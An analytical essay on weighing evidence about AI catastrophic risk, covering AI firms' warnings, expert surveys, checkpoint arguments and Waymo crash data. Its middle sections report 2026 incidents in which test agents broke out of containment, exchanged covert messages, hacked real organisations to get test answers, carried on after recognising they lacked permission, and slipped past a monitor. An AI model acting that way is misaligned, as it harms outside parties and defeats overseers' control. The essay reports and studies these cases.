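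The website The State of AI argued before the filing that the prospectus would be a real test. Talk of existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic until then, but its officers and directors would have to sign the prospectus, and four of the world's largest banks would back it. That argument is right about statements of fact, because if Anthropic had invented a break-in by its own models, it would have lied to investors and frightened customers for nothing. It is less convincing about predictions, because investors are much more likely to sue over a danger the company left out than over one it warned of that never arrived.

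### What the warnings have cost

Warnings that a company makes outside its prospectus can increase its legal exposure. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also warned its views might bring political trouble, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment over government contracts and visas for its staff.

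These fears come from the same lawyers' list as the rest, so they should be given the same reduced weight. But some of the hostility already existed. Trump had attacked Amodei by name in September, and in February had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The February order is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic lost that government business over a dispute about military use, not over predictions of extinction. Nolan reports that the company had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

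Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, made the clearest personal sacrifice. He resigned in September 2026 after three years at the company and gave up his shares to leave, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. In posts about his resignation, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." About 100 million people saw the posts, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

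Coxon's decision to give up his shares matters more than the denial. If talk of doom raises Anthropic's value, people who own part of the company have a reason to join in, and he no longer had that reason. He may have wanted attention, but he would have given up a lot of money to get it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems follow human intentions, answered that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for doing this in far more capable systems. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade at above 10%. He still works at Anthropic and may benefit from its success, but admitting that it has no plan makes the company look bad.

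Coxon and Hubinger make it hard to argue that the fear is only a sales technique, but they don't show that it is justified. People who join a company founded to deal with dangerous AI are more likely than most engineers to believe in the danger before they join, and colleagues who share a belief can reinforce it. The public also hears about the one person who resigned over the danger, not the others who might have. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated don't resign over it or write posts that 100 million people read.

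### How far the conclusion moves

The likelihood ratio shows how much the weight of a company's admission depends on its motive. A reader might think there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger to humanity, and then hear an AI company say that it does.

If warnings help sales, the company might well give one even if the danger isn't real. Suppose it has an 80% chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. The ratio of 80 to 60 is about 1.3, so the reader's 10% estimate rises only to 13%.

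If warnings hurt sales, a company would often keep quiet even about a real danger, as the asbestos companies did, but it would hardly ever invent one. Suppose the probability that it gives a warning is 40% if the danger is real and 5% if it isn't. A warning is then 8 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the reader's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to 47%.

| Assumption | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | A reader at 10% moves to | A reader at 50% moves to |
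|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings help sales | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% | 57% |
| Warnings hurt sales | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% | 89% |
| Either is equally likely | 60% | 32.5% | 1.8 | 17% | 65% |

The last row is for a reader who can't tell which story is true. It averages the two chances of a warning, which gives a ratio of 1.8, much closer to 1.3 than to 8. A company that profits from a warning is much more likely to give a false one, so even a moderate suspicion of this motive removes most of the admission's value as evidence.

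These numbers are all invented, and readers can substitute their own. The first row seems roughly right for the 2023 statement, which did its signatories little harm and made their products sound momentous. A report that a company's own models broke into other people's systems belongs nearer the second row. But such a report supports the narrower claim that present systems sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for, and showing a danger to humanity takes further evidence.

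### Why four chief executives are not four witnesses

The support of all four leaders in one day looked impressive, partly because they are rivals who seldom agree. Suppose each statement alone had a likelihood ratio of 2. If the four were independent, the ratios would multiply to 16, and the reader at 10% would move to 64%. If the other three were certain to endorse the essay once Amodei published it, whether or not the danger was real, their support would add nothing, so the ratio would stay at 2 and the reader would move to 18%. If each of those three endorsements had a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio would be about 3.5 and the reader would move to 28%.

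The low end of that range is more plausible. Altman and Musk were responding to the essay and used its author's first name, and Hassabis called it a step in the right direction. All of them knew about the same break-in at Hugging Face and faced the same pressure from members of Congress, who were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that slowing down voluntarily may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Musk had another reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres.

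Even the idea of "pacing" predated September. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* shows that employees had asked for it in July and that Altman and other leaders had said they supported it. Amodei's essay took its title from the employees' letter.

The 2023 statement has a similar weakness. Hundreds of people signed one sentence that somebody else had written. They found it acceptable, but the count doesn't show how many had examined the danger themselves. Two people who reached the same view independently and by different routes could count for more than several hundred signatures. One might be a security engineer who studied the break-ins, and the other a researcher at another company who saw models deceive their testers before reading about anyone else's results.

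### Sceptics, and people with nothing to sell

Sceptics have interests too. Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, and a slower industry would buy fewer of them. Sacks and Palihapitiya are technology investors. Ng founded an AI education business and a fund that starts AI companies, so a frightened public or a strict law could cost him money. He complains that talk of extinction puts students off AI, which would also mean fewer customers for his education business.

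Their reassurances are weak evidence by the test applied to Amodei. Suppose a chip seller would call the danger exaggerated with 90% probability if it is exaggerated and 80% if it is real. A reader who thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real would then lower that estimate to 9%. The sceptics may still be right, because an argument can be sound whatever its author owns, and a reader who has checked Ng's reasoning no longer needs to trust him. Robotaxi companies also have an interest in claiming that their cars are safer than human drivers, so those claims need data that outsiders can check.

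Professional interests are less obvious than shares but work in a similar way. Academics who specialise in exposing hype get more attention when they find some. Karpf often dissects technology leaders' manifestos, and Chakravorti, in criticising the prospectus, promotes a register of AI risks that he created. Safety organisations raise money because people are worried. Politicians also gain from popular fears, and the September outcry came about two months before the midterm elections.

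Statements that go against the speaker's own interests therefore deserve more weight. Huang's concession that concerns about AI safety are legitimate counts for more than his dismissal of the doom scenarios. Redwood Research's work depends on AI being hard to control, so its finding that OpenAI's agents had no longer-term scheme counts for more than the same claim from OpenAI would.

Someone with no stake has no reason to mislead, but may also have no evidence. A retired teacher who fears AI after watching the news would give the same sincere warning if the news were wrong, so the warning's likelihood ratio is about 1. The best witnesses have seen the evidence and gain nothing from what they say about it. Such people are scarce in AI because most of the evidence is inside the companies, where the people who see it usually have a financial stake. Coxon comes fairly close, having had access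 to the evidence and given up the shares.

### "It is dangerous" and "we are handling it"

AI companies usually warn that their technology is dangerous and vouch for their own values at the same time. Anthropic's founders told investors in one letter that anything so powerful can be used for ill and that theirs is "a deeply values-driven organization". The first claim is at least partly against their interest. Any company, careful or careless, would make the second, so it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence either way. A reader who trusts Anthropic more for admitting the danger can easily come to trust its safety promises more too, though the admission doesn't support them.

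The admissions are evidence against the second claim. ABC News quotes Anthropic as telling investors that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have circumvented them. According to Nolan, the company also expects that it may get worse at measuring whether its models behave as intended, because they have become better at concealing what they do. It doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident. Chakravorti objects that the prospectus counts harms only as costs to Anthropic's shareholders and has no comparable account of the harm to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to inform investors about such costs, so it shouldn't be read as a safety plan.

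Anthropic's main evidence that it is handling the danger is its decision to let in outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. He thinks the evaluators would more likely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

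Karpf's argument is a prediction that people can check as the arrangement develops. They can ask who pays the evaluators, whether Anthropic can dismiss them, whether they may publish findings the company dislikes, and how many later take jobs there. An evaluator's report that delayed a profitable model would be much better evidence of careful handling than another warning from the chief executive.

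## Examining the evidence on dangerous AI

Company reports of break-ins are only part of the evidence on dangerous AI, which varies in how close it comes to actual harm. From weakest to strongest, it can consist of:

1. argument alone: someone reasons that a harm could happen;
2. behaviour in constructed tests: an AI system does something harmful in a scenario that researchers built to see whether it would;
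3. unintended behaviour in real use: a system does something nobody asked for during ordinary work, with little or no damage;
4. harm at small scale;
5. harm at large scale.

Evidence further up this ladder is harder to dismiss, but a danger with only weak evidence may still be large. Molina and Rowland had little more than laboratory chemistry when they warned about CFCs, and they were right. The fear of grey goo was only ever supported by argument. Evidence of human extinction can't reach the top of the ladder, because nobody would be left to record it, so it is more useful to examine how strong the evidence is for each step that could lead there.

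### Misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons

The claim that people will use AI for cyberattacks has the best evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed had Chinese state backing had used its Claude models to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*, a government summary of a large expert review, lists cyberattacks among the real-world harms with growing evidence. This evidence shows harm on a small scale. How much AI adds is less clear, since criminals broke into computers long before AI existed and defenders now use the same models.

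The evidence on biological weapons consists of arguments and tests. In a related experiment on chemical weapons in 2022, Urbina and colleagues had an AI system for designing medicines look for poisons instead. It generated thousands of candidates, some potentially deadlier than known chemical weapons, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*. But to turn a design into a weapon, someone still has to get the materials, make the substance and spread it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that these practical barriers leave substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases the real risk.

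Companies have taken precautions before knowing whether they were needed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections meant to keep the model from helping people make such weapons, though it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to require them.

### What experts concluded in February 2026

Claims about loss of control are different because they concern an AI system itself doing something its makers don't want. Much of the early evidence came from constructed tests. Anthropic has described scenarios in which models altered records, hid a change to computer code and steered a human colleague, and earlier ones in which models resorted to blackmail. It calls these cases early warning signs, not real-world incidents. Researchers often design such scenarios to leave a model few good options, which makes bad behaviour more likely than in ordinary work.

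The broadest review of the evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other contributors. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it.

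The experts found that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, although they were improving in relevant areas. To escape control, a system would need to carry out long plans on its own, evade its overseers and stop them from intervening. Existing models could do limited versions of some of these things, but could not reliably do them all together. A summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, so a test before release might miss a dangerous ability. According to ASIS International, some experts called a future loss of control implausible, while others thought it likely enough to take seriously.

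### The incidents of 2026

Five months later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skill had escaped a closed environment and carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account in August. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to leave each other messages. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of messages at more than 70,000. The agents were searching for the answers to their test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198.

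Some agents wrote that the hacking was unethical and took no part. One noted that it had no permission to attack a real company and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how significant it was. Their repairs happened to delete the agents' messages, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own models. That makes it hard to believe that the affair was a marketing stunt, a theory that Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls ridiculous.

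OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that models had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. Anthropic described this as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

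By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It had found a fourth incident that the first search missed, and it concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that their targets were real. When researchers reran one model with clearer signs, it usually attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real target, and in July Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism, but in most reruns that model kept going. A company's first account of an incident may therefore be too favourable even when the company volunteers it.

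The British government's AI Security Institute had worse results with one of the same models. In 9 of 43 test runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in Anthropic's July search was about 1 in 23,500. Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use. The British testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose and asked it to hack, while most of the runs Anthropic searched probably never reached a real target.

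Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which models, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. But the cases came from internal use as well as from tests, so they are evidence of unintended behaviour outside hacking exercises.

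### What the incidents prove

The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models have, because they wanted the hacking tests to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that if its current monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

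So the incidents are poor evidence about what a customer's chatbot will do, but better evidence about the models themselves. That matters because a thief who stole a model could run it without the safeguards. Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tried one of its new monitors on the record of its most worrying incident, the monitor missed the incident because it classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning.

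The incidents show that agents can work for days towards a goal that nobody chose, get past barriers and harm outsiders. That goes some way beyond what the experts described in February. OpenAI called the affair a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities made loss-of-control incidents possible. But the agents did not keep control of anything once people understood what was happening and intervened. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that models had goals beyond their tasks, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, but they were trying to pass a test.

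Outsiders have checked only part of this evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. That is a short time to investigate an incident involving thousands of agents.

Reassurances about AI need checking too. In early 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a catastrophe. An early version of that model had broken into a real system in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. The break-in wasn't a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute the report, but it shows that Anthropic lacked relevant evidence about how the model could behave.

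The table shows how far each claim had got by December 2026.

| Claim | Strongest evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI for cyberattacks | Harm at small scale | A very damaging attack that would have failed without AI |
| People use AI to make biological weapons | Constructed tests | Proof that AI gets someone past the practical barriers |
| People lose control of AI agents for a few days | Harm at small scale, with safeguards off | The same with safeguards on |
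| People lose control of AI for good | Argument, with incidents that illustrate some steps | Agents that stay in control when people try to stop them |
| AI causes human extinction | Argument | Most of the steps |

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), both computer scientists, make one of the most careful cases against alarm in *AI as Normal Technology*. They also call electricity normal, so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is usually slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. Rules and the fear of lawsuits slow adoption further where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades.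 According to Aalborg University's summary, they think existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control.

They apply the same reasoning to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips consumes the world's resources to do so. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable at less important work before anyone gave it that much power, and that one that misunderstood its orders so badly would fail long before then.

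This is a strong argument against scenarios in which people hand over power carelessly and all at once. It applies less well to the July incident, because nobody had adopted the agents or given them access to Hugging Face, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Slow adoption limits the harm from AI in use, but not the harm an AI system can do during development.

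Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the damage was small and the remedies were ordinary, such as isolating test systems better, monitoring them and deciding who may stop a test. That is true so far, but it is harder to say whether ordinary remedies will keep working. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, though it doesn't show that AI will break from them.

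### Will there be many chances to intervene?

Other sceptics grant that a superintelligence could be dangerous but expect people to stop it in time. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers in Belgium and one at Utrecht University, call this the checkpoints argument and reconstruct it from popular articles. Before AI could destroy humanity, people would have to:

- build a superintelligence;
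- give up control of the resources it needs, such as electricity and computer chips;
- automate the whole economy, so that it no longer needed human workers;
- give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- fail to switch it off.

Some skeptics have argued that people could stop a dangerous AI at any stage. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, tamper-proof computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that if an AI tried to wipe people out, they would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was himself calling AI an existential risk, mainly because people could misuse it.

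Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because they think a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack its way to weapons and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They think people have a better chance of stopping it before it exists, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either, noting that no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for that institute.

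Their reply depends heavily on defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually everything. Anything that fits this definition will probably outwit its guards. But people would probably first face systems with uneven abilities, such as one that was brilliant at hacking and mediocre at running a power station, and the reply doesn't show whether people could stop those.

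The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Schmidt was half right, since people did notice the agents and stop them, but weeks after the first signs. Two companies also paused some training, which weakens the claim that competitors never will. The legal site Lawfare reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public. So governments can intervene too, but a ban on release would not have stopped OpenAI's prototype. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal view by one of the outside investigators, warns in its subtitle that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get".

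The number of checkpoints matters less than whether they would fail together. Suppose there are five, and people have an 80% chance of stopping the danger at each. If the checkpoints are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a commercial or military race leads people to ignore every checkpoint. The chance that all of them fail rises to just over 10%, and a sixth checkpoint would hardly reduce it.

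### Do extinction scenarios rest on doubtful assumptions?

The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction has several steps, and critics doubt most of them. Proponents argue that people cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI system, and that almost any goal would give the system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. They expect the system to improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people, and then to resist correction without anyone being able to stop it.

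There is now good evidence for the first of these assumptions. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve security problems, but the agents tried to get the marks without solving them. There is a little evidence for the second, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access that might be useful to the group. But they were not trying to survive or to gain power for its own sake. There is no comparable evidence that a system can improve itself without limit, or that people would be helpless against it.

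The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts another assumption, that a superintelligent system would not care about human values such as the rule against killing everyone. The July incident suggests that understanding a rule isn't enough to make an AI follow it. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in, while another recognised that it had no permission and attacked anyway. Better training may increase the number that refuse, but it would have to work in nearly every case if a few agents could do serious damage.

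Critics also argue that AI is dangerous only when people design, use or regulate it badly. Human error did contribute to the incidents of 2026, from the mistaken internet connection to the warning signs in May. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if every failure counts as human error, the claim is true but uninformative. Finding out which errors could lead to a catastrophe still requires studying the catastrophe itself.

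Doubt about every step makes the conclusion less likely, but its probability is not necessarily negligible. As in Ng's calculation, much depends on the figures. If each of five steps has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. If each has only a 6% chance, the chance of all five is about one in a million.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey on the question. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal responded, about 15% of those invited. Randomly assigned groups answered different versions of the question. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%,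 but the average was 16% because a minority gave very high figures. Another group estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. Their median answer was 10%.

Those two medians are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction by all routes combined. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made the danger easier to imagine, and a median that can double because of a few extra words is not a precise measurement.

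The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts on various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years. The participants spent months exchanging arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

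| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023, different wording | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

Individual estimates vary far more, from Ng's 1 in 10 million to Amodei's 10% to 25%. Both know the technology well, but their estimates differ by at least a factor of a million.

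These numbers are weak evidence. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting extinctions, so we can't tell which experts are good at it. Building AI systems gives people little practice in forecasting what societies do with them. The researchers who answered the survey may have been more or less worried than the large majority who didn't. Superforecasters have a better claim to general forecasting skill, but those in the tournament gave AI only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. All these estimates were made before the incidents of 2026.

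The surveys show that concern is common among people who build AI, not only among a few activists or chief executives, so it is not a fringe view. But it would be wrong to quote the 5% figure as a measurement.

A lack of such estimates would not be reassuring either. Nobody surveyed chemists in 1925 about what leaded petrol would do to children, and a survey might well have found them unworried. Low estimates would be reassuring only if they came from people who had looked for the danger with methods likely to find it.

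### What each side should expect by the end of 2028

It is hard to agree in advance on what evidence would count against either side. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. Even the best question would have narrowed the gap between the groups only slightly. The sceptics thought the danger, if it existed, lay much further off, so they would learn little from a few quiet or eventful years.

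There is more to observe now, and the two views do lead to different expectations.

| What to watch | If the sceptics are right | If the worried side is right |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with safeguards on | Rare and minor | More frequent and more damaging as agents improve |
| Detection | Companies catch agents within hours | Companies keep learning about intrusions from the victims |
| What agents are after | Shortcuts on tasks that people gave them | Access or resources that they keep after the task ends |
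| Repeat tests | Newer models misbehave less and less | Progress stalls, or appears in tests but not in use |
| Biological weapons | Novices with AI still fail at the practical work | Novices with AI succeed in supervised trials with harmless substances |

Repeat tests can be compared with Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, in which the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Sceptics should expect the rate to be close to zero by 2028. The researchers whom Axios cites expect that better security alone will not prevent further incidents, so they should expect new ones even at companies that have tightened security.

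Some people who worry about dangerous AI think a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. If so, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous system would be almost as likely to show it as a safe one. They may be right, but they need to name some other observation that would count against their view, such as researchers inspecting a model's internal activity and finding no sign of concealment.

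Both sides also need more than a count of incidents, because companies will be running many more agents in 2028 and searching their records more thoroughly. The number of reports could therefore rise even if each agent had become safer. Anthropic searched 481 million records the second time and still found only the four serious incidents it already knew about. A fair comparison in 2028 would use the number of serious incidents per million hours of agents' work, with the same definition of "serious" and an equally thorough search.

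## Examining the evidence on self-driving cars

Counting crashes per million miles can show whether many of the warnings about self-driving cars are right, but Waymo is the only American company that publishes enough data for outsiders to do this properly. Nobody yet has a comparable reliable figure for AI agents, such as serious incidents per million hours of work.

### What people promised and feared

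Early promises about self-driving cars were badly wrong about dates. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk said that his car company, Tesla, would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, is now the largest American operator. Its whole fleet in November 2026 was 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Anyone who warned in 2016 that unready robotaxis would fill the streets within a few years was relying on the same mistaken timetable.

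The fear that a self-driving car would kill someone came true on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking in self-driving mode. A backup driver was supposed to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

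American drivers were then involved in about one death for every 90 million miles, and Uber's test cars had driven perhaps 3 million. Cars as safe as human drivers would have had about a 3% chance of killing someone in that distance, and cars ten times as deadly about a 28% chance. So even one death was fairly strong evidence against Uber's test programme. It was weaker evidence about other companies, which had different software and supervised their drivers differently.

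The second well-known case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal safety regulator and later paid a penalty for the omission. According to a California State Assembly paper, it also lost its state permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

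A human driver caused the first collision, and a good human driver might not have avoided the second. But most people would have realised somebody was under the car. Cruise's silence matters just as much in judging the evidence, because nearly all crash data on robotaxis starts with a report from the company that runs them.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They supposed that the cars were exactly that deadly and worked out how often such cars would have a clean record by luck. If deaths occur independently at a steady rate, the probability of no deaths in *m* hundred million miles is e^(−1.09*m*), where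 e is about 2.718. To be 95% confident that the cars are no worse than people, this probability must be no more than 5%:

e^(−1.09*m*) = 0.05

*m* = ln(20) ÷ 1.09 = 3.00 ÷ 1.09 = 2.75

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles without a death, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before companies sold them.

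Waymo has now driven about that far, mostly by carrying paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports another 33.3 million miles in California alone over the next three months, so Waymo must have passed 275 million in July.

But the calculation applies only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a fair comparison has to include this death because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes where a driver was blameless. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

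### Waymo's own figures

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury data give a clearer result sooner. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 841 fewer. If 841 is 82.1% of the crashes expected from human drivers, the expected number is 841 divided by 0.821, or 1,024, which leaves 183 for Waymo's cars. Dividing both by 271.3 million miles gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, matching the rates Waymo publishes. The same method works for the other main outcomes.

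| Outcome | Waymo's claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 fewer (82%) | 1,024 | 183 |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 357 fewer (82%) | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 55 fewer (95%) | 58 | 3 |

Only the last column counts actual crashes. The "expected" column is an estimate, and the percentages depend heavily on it. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Its estimate for human drivers varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's largest reduction, 90% in San Francisco, is therefore due more to the high estimate for human drivers there than to any difference in how its own cars perform.

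### The insurance institute's count

In a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) started with the incidents that self-driving companies reported to the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas human drivers often don't report even a real crash. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each. They answered yes or maybe for 159, and treated every "maybe" as a yes.

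Of those crashes, 64 involved Waymos with nobody at the wheel. These cars drove almost 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the true reduction was probably between 60% and 75%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis.

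The result for Austin was less favourable, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for people. But Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 3% higher. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the early result was probably due to chance.

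The results for San Francisco are harder to reconcile. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes there, based on 25 crashes in 16 million miles, while Waymo's own analysis finds its largest reduction in injuries in that city. Part of the reason is that the first figure covers all crashes and the second only those with injuries, but the difference in estimated crash rates for human drivers matters more. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, and counted 1.27 injury crashes per million miles by human drivers. Waymo's estimate of 6.71 is more than five times as high. It gives more weight to the busy streets where Waymo drives most, and adds crashes that people probably didn't report.

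Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but the data show a benefit even without them. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 55% fewer than the institute's figure of 1.49 for human drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because it includes every injury that anyone alleged after a Waymo crash but only injuries that the police recorded after other crashes. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but it would be hard to argue that there is none.

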